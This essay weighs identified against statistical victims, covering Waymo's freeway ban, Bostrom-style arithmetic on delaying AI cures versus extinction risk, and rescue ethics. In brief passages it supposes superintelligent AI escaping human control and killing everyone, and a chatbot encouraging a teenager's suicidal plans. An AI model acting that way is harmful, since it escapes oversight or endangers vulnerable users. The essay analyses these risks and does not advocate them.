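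On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the cars had also entered construction zones in May. Waymo had then stopped its freeway service, updated the software and resumed in late July. After the order, it also suspended freeway rides in its other cities. California will lift the restriction when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can deal safely with construction zones and emergency vehicles.

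Potter's article reported the order alongside Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. The two are consistent, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too little for a reliable result. Entering a construction zone without hitting anyone also isn't counted as a crash, so if the department had waited for the crash rate to rise, it would have acted only after a car hit a construction worker.

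The order may have its own drawbacks. Some passengers will have longer journeys on surface streets, and others will take the freeway with a human driver, who might crash. Nobody yet knows whether human drivers are more dangerous on freeways than Waymo's cars. But the order is easier to defend than a ban on all of Waymo's driving would have been, because the cars had repeated the error after the company said it had fixed it, and the restriction covered only the roads where the error happened.

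### The cost of waiting

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argued in the New York Times in December 2025 that the United States should treat driverless cars as a public-health breakthrough. Slotkin compared Waymo's results with a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients the inferior one. The comparison gives some weight to the people who would otherwise be hurt.

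The comparison with a trial is imperfect because researchers assign patients to treatments at random, whereas Waymo chooses where its cars drive. A successful trial supports using the treatment on patients like those in the study. Similarly, Waymo's results support putting more Waymo cars on the streets of warm cities, but not sending them onto freeways or into snow, or allowing another company's cars on the road.

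The best-known estimate of how many people would die because of a wait for safer driverless cars is from RAND, the think tank behind the 1950 bombing study. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing the cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In many of the futures they modelled, waiting led to hundreds of thousands more deaths over several decades. Waymo cites this work as a reason not to wait for perfection. People make the same kind of argument about delayed cures.

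If driverless cars were 10% safer than human drivers and did half of all American driving, they would prevent about 2,000 of the 40,000 road deaths each year. A ten-year delay would then lead to about 20,000 more deaths. Early release could save more lives if the cars improved with experience. But nearly all of these benefits depend on driverless cars doing far more driving than they do now, since Waymo's total mileage is less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in one year.

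It would also be very hard to confirm that a new car was 10% safer before releasing it widely. Reliably detecting a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 60 billion miles, more than 200 times as far as Waymo has driven. A regulator following the RAND argument would therefore have to rely on data from less severe crashes and on simulations. Waymo's large reduction in injury crashes is good evidence of this kind, but a company whose cars were only slightly better than human drivers would have trouble proving that they were safer.

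Public reaction could also change the calculation. Teoh and colleagues note that the Cruise dragging and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian were enough to shut down driverless programmes. Koopman thinks the first death clearly caused by a Waymo could threaten the company's existence. If one death can delay the technology for years, even someone who cares only about the total lives saved has a reason to take individual crashes seriously. The RAND comparison also leaves out other ways of saving lives, such as those Smith described to the Senate. Waymo replies, correctly, that safer roads and driverless cars are compatible, but politicians may still pay more attention to one than the other.

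### What to ask of an incident and of an average

An incident can show how a driverless car fails, even before anyone is hurt, but an argument for a general ban also needs evidence that the roads would be safer without the cars, which an incident cannot provide. Waymo's estimate of the injury crashes its cars had avoided rose from 707 at the end of March 2026 to 841 at the end of June. On those figures, human drivers covering the same distance in those three months would have had about 134 more crashes with injuries. The true reduction may be much smaller if many of those trips replaced no human driving, but the incidents involving the girl in Santa Monica and the construction zones give no reason to think that the cars caused more injury crashes than they prevented.

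We can use an average to answer that question for the roads, cities and software it covers, but a parent cannot learn from it whether the cars stop for school buses, nor can a road crew learn whether they recognise a row of cones. A company changes the subject when it answers a question about a particular fault with its overall crash rate, as does a critic who responds to that rate by citing a particular crash.

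## Lives not yet lost: delayed cures and possible catastrophe

Researchers can compare Waymo's crashes with a human crash rate, but they cannot count the patients a future AI will cure or the people it might kill. People who want AI built faster argue on behalf of patients who will die before a cure arrives, while those who want it slowed argue on behalf of everyone who would die if AI escaped human control. Both sides multiply a very large number of people by probabilities that nobody can measure, so changing one assumption can change the total by hundreds of millions of lives.

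### What a later cure would cost

Andreessen wrote in his manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called such preventable deaths "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). He added that AI can save lives "if we let it", because medicine is still in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together (Axios, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023).

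It is wrong to call a regulator who delays a technology for safety's sake a murderer, because the regulator is not deliberately killing anyone. If failing to bring about a cure were murder, an investor who funded a video game instead of a cancer laboratory would also be guilty of it. The claim that people die because of such delays deserves more serious consideration.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, designing and directing experiments. He argues that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that smarter researchers could make them much sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone thought of using it to edit genes. Amodei guesses that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological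 progress in five to ten. The results might include vaccines or treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, prevention of Alzheimer's, a lifespan of 150 years and at least 95% fewer cancer deaths.

Amodei describes these as guesses, and the one about cancer is bold even by his essay's own reasoning. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% drop would take almost 150 years.

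The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. (Another common figure, 150,000 a day, gives 55 million.) These totals include deaths that a slowdown in AI would not cause. To estimate how many it would cause, we need to know what share of the deaths AI could prevent and how likely it is that a year's delay in AI would delay the cures by a year. It also matters how much longer the patients would live. The percentages and years in this table are invented to show how much each assumption matters.

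| Cost of a one-year delay | Share of deaths preventable | Chance that cures are delayed too | Years gained per patient | Deaths | Years of life lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 50% | 50% | 15 | 15.5 million | 233 million |
| Fewer deaths are preventable | 10% | 50% | 15 | 3.1 million | 47 million |
| Cures depend less on AI's pace | 50% | 10% | 15 | 3.1 million | 47 million |
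| Patients gain less time | 50% | 50% | 3 | 15.5 million | 47 million |
| All three are lower | 10% | 10% | 3 | 0.6 million | 2 million |
| All three are higher | 90% | 90% | 40 | 50 million | 2 billion |

The highest total of years lost is about a thousand times the lowest. Counting only deaths also treats a child cured of leukaemia the same as an 85-year-old who survives cancer but dies of a stroke at 88.

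The assumption that advocates defend least is that a slowdown in AI would delay cures. Amodei concedes that cells grow and animals age at their own speed, and that clinical trials would still take time, perhaps about a year for a very effective drug. If trials are holding up a treatment, a cleverer AI may not bring it much sooner. Whether cures are delayed also depends on which AI is slowed. Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown in science and medicine, and a limit on the largest general models could leave specialised medical tools alone. But Amodei expects general models to do a biologist's whole job, and a limit on those models would delay the progress he forecasts.

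People also disagree about how long a pause would delay AI's benefits. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong blogger wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on massive investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause could leave the world without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for a very long time. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) calls this unlikely and compares the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. Grace argues that if the technology is so valuable, people will not forget about it.

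On the starting assumptions above, a 30-year pause would mean 465 million lives lost instead of 15.5 million. Two people who agree about everything medical can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one expects a short pause and the other expects a permanent one.

### What a catastrophe would cost

The best-known warning of catastrophe is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. According to Bostrom, they want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms, though they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

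For AI to kill everyone, somebody would have to build superintelligence, it would have to pursue aims that conflict with human survival, and people would have to be unable to stop it in time. Someone who gives these steps probabilities of 80%, 50% and 25% gets an overall chance of 10%. A sceptic who gives them 50%, 10% and 10% gets 0.5%. Neither is being careless, but with a world population of 8.2 billion, the first estimate implies 820 million expected deaths and the second implies 41 million.

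People who work on AI disagree at least as widely. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) estimates in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that there is about a 50% chance we all die. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) reports in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance above 10% within the next decade. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), an analysis of whether countries would benefit from a moratorium, reports that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, and that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster as severe as extinction or permanent loss of control.

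An argument for a pause also needs an estimate of how much the pause would help. The last column of this table assumes, purely for illustration, that a one-year pause cuts the risk by a tenth.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Who holds roughly this view | Expected deaths | Expected deaths avoided by the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | The sceptic in the example | 41 million | 4 million |
| 5% | The median expert in many surveys | 410 million | 41 million |
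| 10% | Hubinger, who says it is higher | 820 million | 82 million |
| 50% | Irving | 4.1 billion | 410 million |
| Almost 100% | Yudkowsky and Soares, if anyone builds it | Almost 8.2 billion | Almost 820 million |

If 15.5 million people would die because of the year's delay, the sceptic should oppose this pause and everyone else in the table should support it. If AI would have prevented every death in the world that year, the number would be 62 million, and the median expert should oppose the pause too. But nobody knows whether a year's pause would cut the risk by a tenth, by half or not at all.

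In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp object to calculations like these. They point out that surveys of experts collect personal judgements about something that has never happened, whereas the probability of a coin landing heads comes from many tosses. That is a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement like Waymo's crash rate, but treating the chance as zero would be just as much of a guess.

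An expected death toll can also mislead because it matches no possible outcome. At a 5% risk, 410 million deaths is a weighted average of two outcomes, one in which AI kills nobody in this way and one in which it kills everyone.

### Both tolls in one calculation

Bostrom became well known for warning about extinction, so his 2026 paper surprised many readers by arguing that people alive today might gain from accepting a high risk of it. He notes that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone will still die of age or disease. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, for whom both surgery and doing nothing are dangerous.

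The simplest version of the calculation assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

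(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%.

That figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. Bostrom also calculates that if people would live another 60 years instead of 40, the limit drops to 33%. With the 150-year lifespan that Amodei predicts, today's average person would have about 120 years left and the limit would be 67%.

The choice is not really between now and never, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait. Each year of safety research lowers the risk by a fixed fraction, but meanwhile people continue to die. The best waiting time is

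*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which it falls, *m*₀ is the present yearly death rate, which Bostrom sets at 2.5%, and *m*₁ is the rate of 0.07% after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, waiting does not pay.

| Risk if launched today | Best wait if research cuts the risk by 10% a year | Best wait if research cuts it by 50% a year |
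|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

Very fast research shortens the wait because the danger soon passes, but very slow research can shorten it too, because people die while the risk hardly changes. The formula also implies that when research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the wait ends once the risk has fallen to about 19%, however high it started. The launch date that is best for life expectancy would then still carry an almost one in five chance of killing everyone.

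Bostrom overstates the harm of short delays by assuming too high a death rate. He uses a constant 2.5% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.76% of the world's population a year, since most people are not yet old. With a rate of 1%, to allow for today's population ageing during the wait, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is more than eight years instead of eight months. A 5% risk would still favour an immediate launch.

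In the paper's later versions, waiting becomes more attractive if people care less about years in the distant future, and less attractive if life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, these additions change the best wait from 9.4 years to between about seven and eleven.

A more important change is to let the speed of safety research vary. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because researchers can then test that system directly. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause would usually last months or a few years, with an earlier release if the system passes safety tests and a later one if it fails them.

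Even a pause at that stage has dangers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another formal model, separates the danger of taking the next step in AI development from the danger of the system a laboratory already has. A pause stops only the first danger. Bostrom also lists ways a badly run pause could backfire. Work might move to militaries or less careful countries, computing power might pile up and cause a sudden leap when the pause ends, or a temporary ban might become permanent. For such reasons, he says the calculation does not by itself support any policy.

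### Whom the calculation leaves out

Bostrom counts only the length and quality of existing people's lives, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. Under this view, if everyone died tomorrow, the people who would otherwise have been born later would not count. In much of his earlier work, Bostrom gave those future people enormous weight.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's restriction a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then disown it as one exercise among several. Haggstrom also thinks Bostrom misjudges what living people want. He expects that the average person, asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question crazy rather than answer 95% or even 1%. Because the gamble involves everyone, he argues that developers should first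 obtain the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom's paper does not mention.

The strongest of these objections is about consent. In the surgery comparison, the patient decides whether to have the operation, whereas a few companies and governments would make the decision about superintelligence for billions of people, many of whom feel well.

Other critics replied to Bostrom directly in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that a count of healthy years omits other things existing people want, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

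Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view is worth working out even if it is not the whole truth, because it may be part of a better view. He added that governments spend far more on people alive now than on those who might live in future millennia. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

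That reply seems right, and it changes the calculation substantially. Anyone who gives even modest weight to humanity's future has a reason to wait longer than Bostrom's formula implies, though how much longer depends on that weight.

Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper as vague support for acceleration and forget its restrictions. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark soon provided an example in his newsletter, where he introduced the paper with the words "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). A reader who stopped there would think that Bostrom had recommended a policy.

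### A parent, a child and the argument they stand for

The people who would die because of a delayed cure or a future catastrophe cannot yet be identified, so advocates choose someone to stand for them. Amodei does this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), recalling a father whose fatal disease became curable only a few years later and mentioning that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. *Machines of Loving Grace* had described a hoped-for future in which any disease would sound as remote to children as scurvy or bubonic plague.

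In a 2023 article in Time, Yudkowsky made the opposite case by describing the grief of watching a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking that she would not get the chance to grow up. Haggstrom, who is 58, worries about not reaching 65.

Whether an appeal features a parent or a child affects which policy it supports. In Bostrom's model, the old and the sick gain most from an early launch because they may not survive a wait, while the young and healthy have time to wait for the risk to fall. An appeal about a dying father therefore makes speed look humane, while one about a little girl favors caution. Bostrom notes that real families complicate this, because grandparents also care about their grandchildren's future and the young about their parents' survival, but he suspects that these concerns roughly cancel out.

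Such a figure illustrates an argument when it helps the audience understand a premise that has separate support. The death of Amodei's father shows how much the date of a cure matters to particular people, which is easy to forget when reading a table. It does not show that AI would have produced the cure sooner, or that slowing AI now would delay the next one. Likewise, the girl with the loose tooth makes clear what extinction would mean, but her example is no evidence of whether its probability is 1% or 90%.

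A person's story replaces the argument when the audience is expected to accept the disputed premise out of sympathy. One test is to remove the person and see which claims still have evidence. Another is to consider a person the other side could cite. If the daughter in Yudkowsky's article had leukaemia, she would be an equally good reason to develop AI faster.

Amodei's September essay passes this check better than most, because it does not use his father's death to argue for speed. He still predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but concludes that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. The story shows readers that he knows the harm a slowdown may do. It may also make them trust him more, which is a separate matter. It does not settle who should set the pace, a question David Karpf (2026) raised in *Who Should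 Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf welcomed Amodei's worry about a commercial race but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, given that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

A victim chosen to represent a larger group may also be atypical of it. Most people who die in a given year are old, and many have several illnesses, so curing one would give them less time than it would have given a parent who died in middle age. An honest advocate could say so, or describe an 85-year-old as well. The child in the catastrophe argument is typical in one respect, since extinction would kill people of every age, but her death is only a possibility, while millions of patients will certainly die next year. Whether that certainty gives the patients a stronger claim is a separate moral question.

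### Too little attention to the future, or too much

Some people who worry about extinction think others neglect the risk because of the identifiable victim effect. In the charity experiments, however, identifying a victim made at most a tiny difference to what people gave, which gives this explanation little support. A simpler explanation is that many people think extinction is very unlikely, or have never thought about it. The effect would also not favour one side of the debate, because patients who will die waiting for a delayed drug cannot be identified either.

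Extinction is also less neglected than it was. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to Smith, the post had 170 million views within days. Readers were responding to an identifiable person, though he was a witness rather than a victim. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere and some evidence that insiders are worried, but it does not establish how large the risk is.

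Müller and Spielkamp make nearly the opposite complaint, that the future gets too much attention. In their view, talk of saving or destroying humanity presents superintelligence as inevitable, so citizens discuss how to survive it instead of whether they want it and who should be accountable for the systems already in use. Calculations that give great weight to future generations can make any present injustice look trivial. They argue that this emphasis also suits AI companies, which can fund research on distant dangers and appear responsible without paying for the harm they do today.

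The experiments on headlines gave no sign that warnings of extinction make individuals care less about present harms. But they did not measure effects on money and political influence, which are Müller and Spielkamp's main concerns. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, directed to AI safety research, but this does not show that the money would otherwise have gone to people harmed by biased software.

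Their objection to counting endless future generations does not apply to the totals above, which include only people alive now. Even at a risk of 1%, the expected toll is 82 million. Their argument about responsibility is stronger. If a company says that its technology might kill everyone, or might cure cancer, the public can reasonably ask what it is doing this year to make the catastrophe less likely and the cure more likely. Coxon similarly blamed two named companies for what they were doing at the time, although the catastrophe was imagined.

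## May an identified person's life count for more?

Calling the identifiable victim effect a bias implies that people are mistaken to respond more strongly to an identified person. Some philosophers agree, but others think the response is often right. Their best arguments apply to people who face almost certain death or whom someone has wronged, and knowing a person's name adds little to those arguments.

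### One trapped miner or three unknown ones

Suppose a rockfall has trapped a miner called Jones, who will die unless the mining company pays for an expensive rescue that is sure to succeed. The same money would buy equipment that cuts the risk of a fatal accident from 4% to 1% for each of the other 100 miners. The equipment would save three lives on average (100 × 0.03), but nobody can know in advance whose. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) discusses a similar case in which the equipment would save two.

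The argument for buying the equipment is that death is as bad for an unknown miner as it is for Jones. Either would lose the rest of their life and leave people grieving. Anyone who accepts this but rescues Jones gives up three lives to save one, and needs a better reason than having heard about Jones first.

Even someone who refuses to add up lives can accept a version of this argument. Suppose the 101 miners choose a rule before the rockfall, knowing it will trap one of them but not which one. If the company pays for the rescue, about four of the other 100 will die in later accidents, so each miner's risk of death is 4 in 101, or about 4%. If the company buys the equipment, the trapped miner and about one other will die, so each miner's risk is about 2%. Before the rockfall, then, the equipment is the better choice for every miner, including Jones.

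Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, defends doing what is best in expectation for everybody. Hare argues that we may act in one person's expected interest when dealing with that person alone, and that dealing with a group can consist of dealing with each member in this way. So before the rockfall, someone who cared about each miner separately would also choose the equipment.

Once Jones is behind the rock, no choice is best for everybody, and Jones can object that the equipment does nothing for him. The company could reply that he has benefited from its policy of putting safety first, but only if it has followed that policy. A company that has neglected safety for years could not cite future miners as its reason for abandoning him.

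### The rule of rescue

Jonsen (1986), in *Bentham in a box*, observed that health planners who weigh the costs and effects of treatments such as heart bypass surgery were unwittingly imitating Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. Jonsen used the term "rule of rescue" for a moral response that such calculations leave out. People throw a rope to someone who is drowning and run into burning buildings without first asking whether the effort would save more lives elsewhere.

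Under the rule of rescue, the company should dig for Jones. But McKie and Richardson (2003), in *The rule of rescue*, treat the rule as an imperative that people feel, and ask whether it comes from duty or sympathy. A strong feeling that we must rescue someone does not establish that we should. One possible justification for the rule is that all the miners work with more confidence if they know that others would come for them. That benefit is real, but it should be weighed with the others and may not outweigh two extra deaths.

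The Rule of Rescue is also harder to defend as government policy than as a response to a person in front of us. Cookson and colleagues (2008), in *Public healthcare resource allocation and the Rule of Rescue*, doubt that a national health policy should exempt one group of unidentified people from the rules of opportunity cost at everyone else's expense. When a health service decides to fund an expensive drug for dying patients, many of those who will receive it are not yet ill, so they are as unidentified as the patients who will lose out because the money has been spent.

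In the essay collection *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015) link the preference for identified people to a habit of spending on treatment instead of prevention. A well-known example is the 2010 rescue of 33 miners in Chile, which cost the government $10 million to $20 million. That is about $300,000 to $600,000 per miner, far less than the roughly $10 million at which American regulators value a statistical life, so the rescue was good value by that standard. Anyone criticising its cost would have to show that spending the same money on safety measures would have saved more people.

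### When one person bears the whole risk

Norman Daniels, one of the volume's editors, argued that the concentration of a risk matters morally. Without help, Jones has no chance of survival, while each of the other miners has a 96% chance. Daniels also suggested that the reason to rescue someone like Jones becomes stronger as the competing risk spreads over more people. Three expected deaths among 1,000 miners would then weigh less against rescuing Jones than three among 100.

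In *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, Stefánsson argues that a given increase in a person's chance of survival has more moral value when that chance is low, just as a pair of shoes is worth more to someone who has none than to someone who has three pairs. This would also explain why it seems fair to toss a coin when two equally deserving patients need the same kidney. On this view, raising one patient's chance from zero to 50% does more good than raising the other's from 50% to 100%.

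How much extra weight this gives Jones depends on how quickly the value of additional chances falls. Suppose, for illustration, that the moral value of a chance is its square root. Rescuing Jones raises his chance from 0 to 1, a gain of 1. The equipment raises each miner's chance from 0.96 to 0.99, a gain of 0.0152, or 1.52 for all 100, so the company should buy the equipment. If the value is the fourth root instead, the total gain from the equipment is only 0.76, and the company should rescue Jones. Stefánsson aims only to justify saving an identified person at the expense of a "somewhat greater number" of statistical ones.

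Stefánsson also allows that raising someone's chance of survival may become more valuable again when that chance is already very close to certainty. That would weaken the argument when applied to most consumer technologies, because each user faces only a tiny risk.

Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, argued against valuing chances of survival in themselves, because people want to live, and a miner who dies in an accident is hardly better off for having had a 96% chance of surviving.

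Spreading chances fairly can also count against an identified person. Suppose a rockfall has trapped five miners, who will all die without help. Rescuers can either dig out Anthony or open a shaft that will free one of the other four, without knowing which. The shaft gives four people a 25% chance each, worth a total of 2 on the square-root scale, while digging out Anthony is worth 1. On this view, Jones has a strong claim because his chance is so low, and knowing who he is makes no difference.

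### What each miner could object to

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject, a view called contractualism. Contractualists compare people's objections one at a time and do not add them up, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death. They disagree about how to measure an objection when nobody knows what will happen.

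Frick measures the strength of each person's objection by their prospects before the decision. Jones can object to losing his life, while each of the others can object only to a risk that is three percentage points higher. Few people would let Jones die just to cut one colleague's risk from 4% to 1%. Since contractualists do not add objections together, the other 99 colleagues make no difference, and the company should rescue Jones. The same reasoning would apply if the equipment would save 30 of 1,000 other miners. Frick concedes that the theory goes too far when enough people would die, and that the total loss of life must then count as well.

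Scanlon originally measured objections by outcomes. If the company rescues Jones, other miners the equipment would have saved will probably die, and their objections will be as strong as his would have been had it let him die. Scanlon uses numbers to break such ties, so three deaths outweigh one.

But the equipment might save fewer than three people. If accidents strike miners independently, the equipment has about an 80% chance of saving at least two and a 5% chance of saving nobody. Rüger (2018) argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that contractualists who judge by outcomes can take such probabilities into account. In Frick's version of the case, the chance of saving at least two is only about 60%, so these contractualists might still rescue Jones.

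Scanlon later changed position and credited Frick's work, but Rüger thinks that was the wrong direction for contractualists. Frick's approach makes the right choice depend on what the rescuers happen to know. Suppose they hear knocking behind the rock but cannot find out which of the 101 miners is there. Given what they know, buying the equipment cuts each miner's risk of death from about 4% to about 2%. On Frick's approach, they should then buy the equipment and leave the person they can hear, but if they learn that it is Jones, they should dig.

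Rüger makes this objection with hostages in glass boxes instead of miners. In that example, Frick's approach would have us sacrifice one hostage to spare 25 others a minor disfigurement, provided nobody knew which hostage would die. This is the kind of trade contractualists wanted to rule out.

The problem with judging by outcomes is that it seems to forbid too much. If enough planes fly, a falling part will almost certainly injure somebody on the ground, and that person's objection to air travel will be stronger than any passenger's objection to a slower journey. Driverless cars are easier to justify, because the people human drivers would otherwise kill have objections as strong as those of the people the cars kill. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to avoid the problems of both approaches by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under.

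In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) defends giving priority to identified people without relying on prospects. Zameska imagines that we must either fire at a person with a revolver that has a bullet in one of its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. Each act has the same chance of killing somebody, but Zameska argues that we should destroy the box, because if it is empty, sparing it would protect nobody and so could not justify shooting at a real person.

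Zameska compares statistical victims to the person who may or may not be in the box. But the other 100 miners certainly exist and only their fate is uncertain, so they are more like the person facing the revolver. Zameska's argument also applies only to choices with equal expected losses, so it would not support favouring Jones over three others.

Hare's 2012 argument gives identified people a similarly limited priority. Rescuing Jones does something very good for one particular person, while the equipment may do something only slightly good for each of 100 people, since there may be no fact about which of them would have died without it. Hare thinks this is a reason to prefer Jones to one statistical miner, but says we have a stronger obligation to two statistical people than to one identified person.

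The table shows how these verdicts change with the number of lives the equipment would save. The equipment would save one life on average if it cut the risk for each of 100 miners from 2% to 1%, and 30 if it cut the risk for each of 1,000 miners from 4% to 1%.

| View | One life | Three lives | 30 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | Either | Equipment | Equipment |
| Value of a chance is its square root | Jones | Equipment | Equipment |
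| Value of a chance is its fourth root | Jones | Jones | Equipment |
| Contractualism judged by prospects (Frick) | Jones | Jones | Jones, unless the total loss of life overrides the theory |
| Contractualism judged by outcomes, allowing for probability (Rüger) | Jones | Probably equipment | Equipment |
| Hare's 2012 argument | Jones | Equipment | Equipment |

Most of these views support rescuing Jones if the equipment saved one life on average, so preferring an identified person is not obviously irrational when the numbers are equal. That preference is much harder to defend when many more lives are at stake.

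### Certainty, blame and causing a death

Jones's name is not the only thing that distinguishes him from the other miners. Suppose the company learns that one of the other 100 is called Bob. Bob is now identified, but his risk is still 4% and he has no better claim to the money than his colleagues. Now suppose the person behind the rock is a visitor whose name nobody knows. The visitor will certainly die without help and seems to have as strong a claim as Jones. If the rescue had only a 20% chance of success, the claim would be weaker, whether or not anyone knew the person's name.

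Jones may have a different kind of claim if the company is to blame for his danger. If it had ignored a legal duty to prop up the tunnel roof, it would be obliged to rescue him because it had put him in danger, even if the money would save more people elsewhere. A charity with the same choice would have no such obligation to him.

Many people also think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Suppose the company could install the equipment only by blasting through the tunnel where Jones was sheltering. Some people who would have bought the equipment and left him there would refuse to blast, even though one person would die and three would live either way. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal plans may help to cause a death, while one that helps with homework and misses signs of distress fails to prevent one. The companies would not be equally responsible, even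 though the two stories could be equally sad.

Companies can sometimes turn a statistical risk into an identified one. Frick allows a decision-maker to rely on general odds when it would be very expensive to find out which people will be harmed, but not when a simple, free test would identify them. By that standard, a company whose software has already flagged a user as suicidal cannot defend ignoring that user by saying the average risk is low.

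### A claim of wrong and a choice of policy

In one of Hare's examples, someone who feeds you contaminated meat acts wrongly and also wrongs you. Parents who sue a chatbot company over a child's death make this kind of claim when they allege that the company failed in a duty it owed to that child. If they are right, any lives its products saved elsewhere do not cancel the wrong. Likewise, a surgeon who injured a patient while operating drunk could not answer that patient's complaint by listing a thousand successful operations.

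Benefits can still be relevant to whether the company did anything wrong. If letting teenagers talk freely about suicide helps many of them, a company may have had good reason to allow it, even though one conversation ended badly. But the same chatbot's diagnosis of a stranger's illness does not help justify that decision.

A company may also owe something to a person it has harmed without doing wrong. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm when part of a plane falls on him. Each of the ten million people in Jeb's position has a one in a million chance of such an injury, so we should expect about ten of them to be injured. Allowing air travel may still be right, especially if airlines take due care, but Endörfer argues that Jeb should be compensated for the injury he actually suffered.

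Endörfer thinks contractualists who judge by prospects can justify only compensation in proportion to the risk. If losing an arm calls for $1 million, a one-in-a-million risk of losing it calls for $1, which would be a callous offer to Jeb. Whatever we think about the best rule for air travel, we need to know what happened to Jeb to decide what he should receive.

A regulator deciding whether teenagers may use chatbots faces a different question from a court hearing a family's claim, because the rule will affect children whom nobody can yet identify. A ban would protect some of them and deprive others of a source of help. A story about one child who died, or about one whom a chatbot helped, does not give either group priority over the other.

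But the regulator can consider how harm and benefit are distributed as well as their totals. If most users gain a little convenience while a few depressed teenagers bear nearly all the danger, the regulator has a reason to give the teenagers more protection than a simple sum would justify. This is Daniels' point about concentrated risk, and it holds even if the regulator never learns their names.

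A court could therefore order a company to pay a family while a regulator let the chatbot stay on the market with better safeguards. A regulator could also ban a product whose maker had broken no duty, if the product did more harm than good.

### Which of the four causes could justify extra weight

Jenni and Loewenstein considered whether each of their four proposed causes of the identifiable victim effect could also justify it. They found vividness the hardest to defend in public policy. A person may reasonably feel more for someone whose picture they have seen, but if a government gave familiar victims priority, who got help would depend on media coverage.

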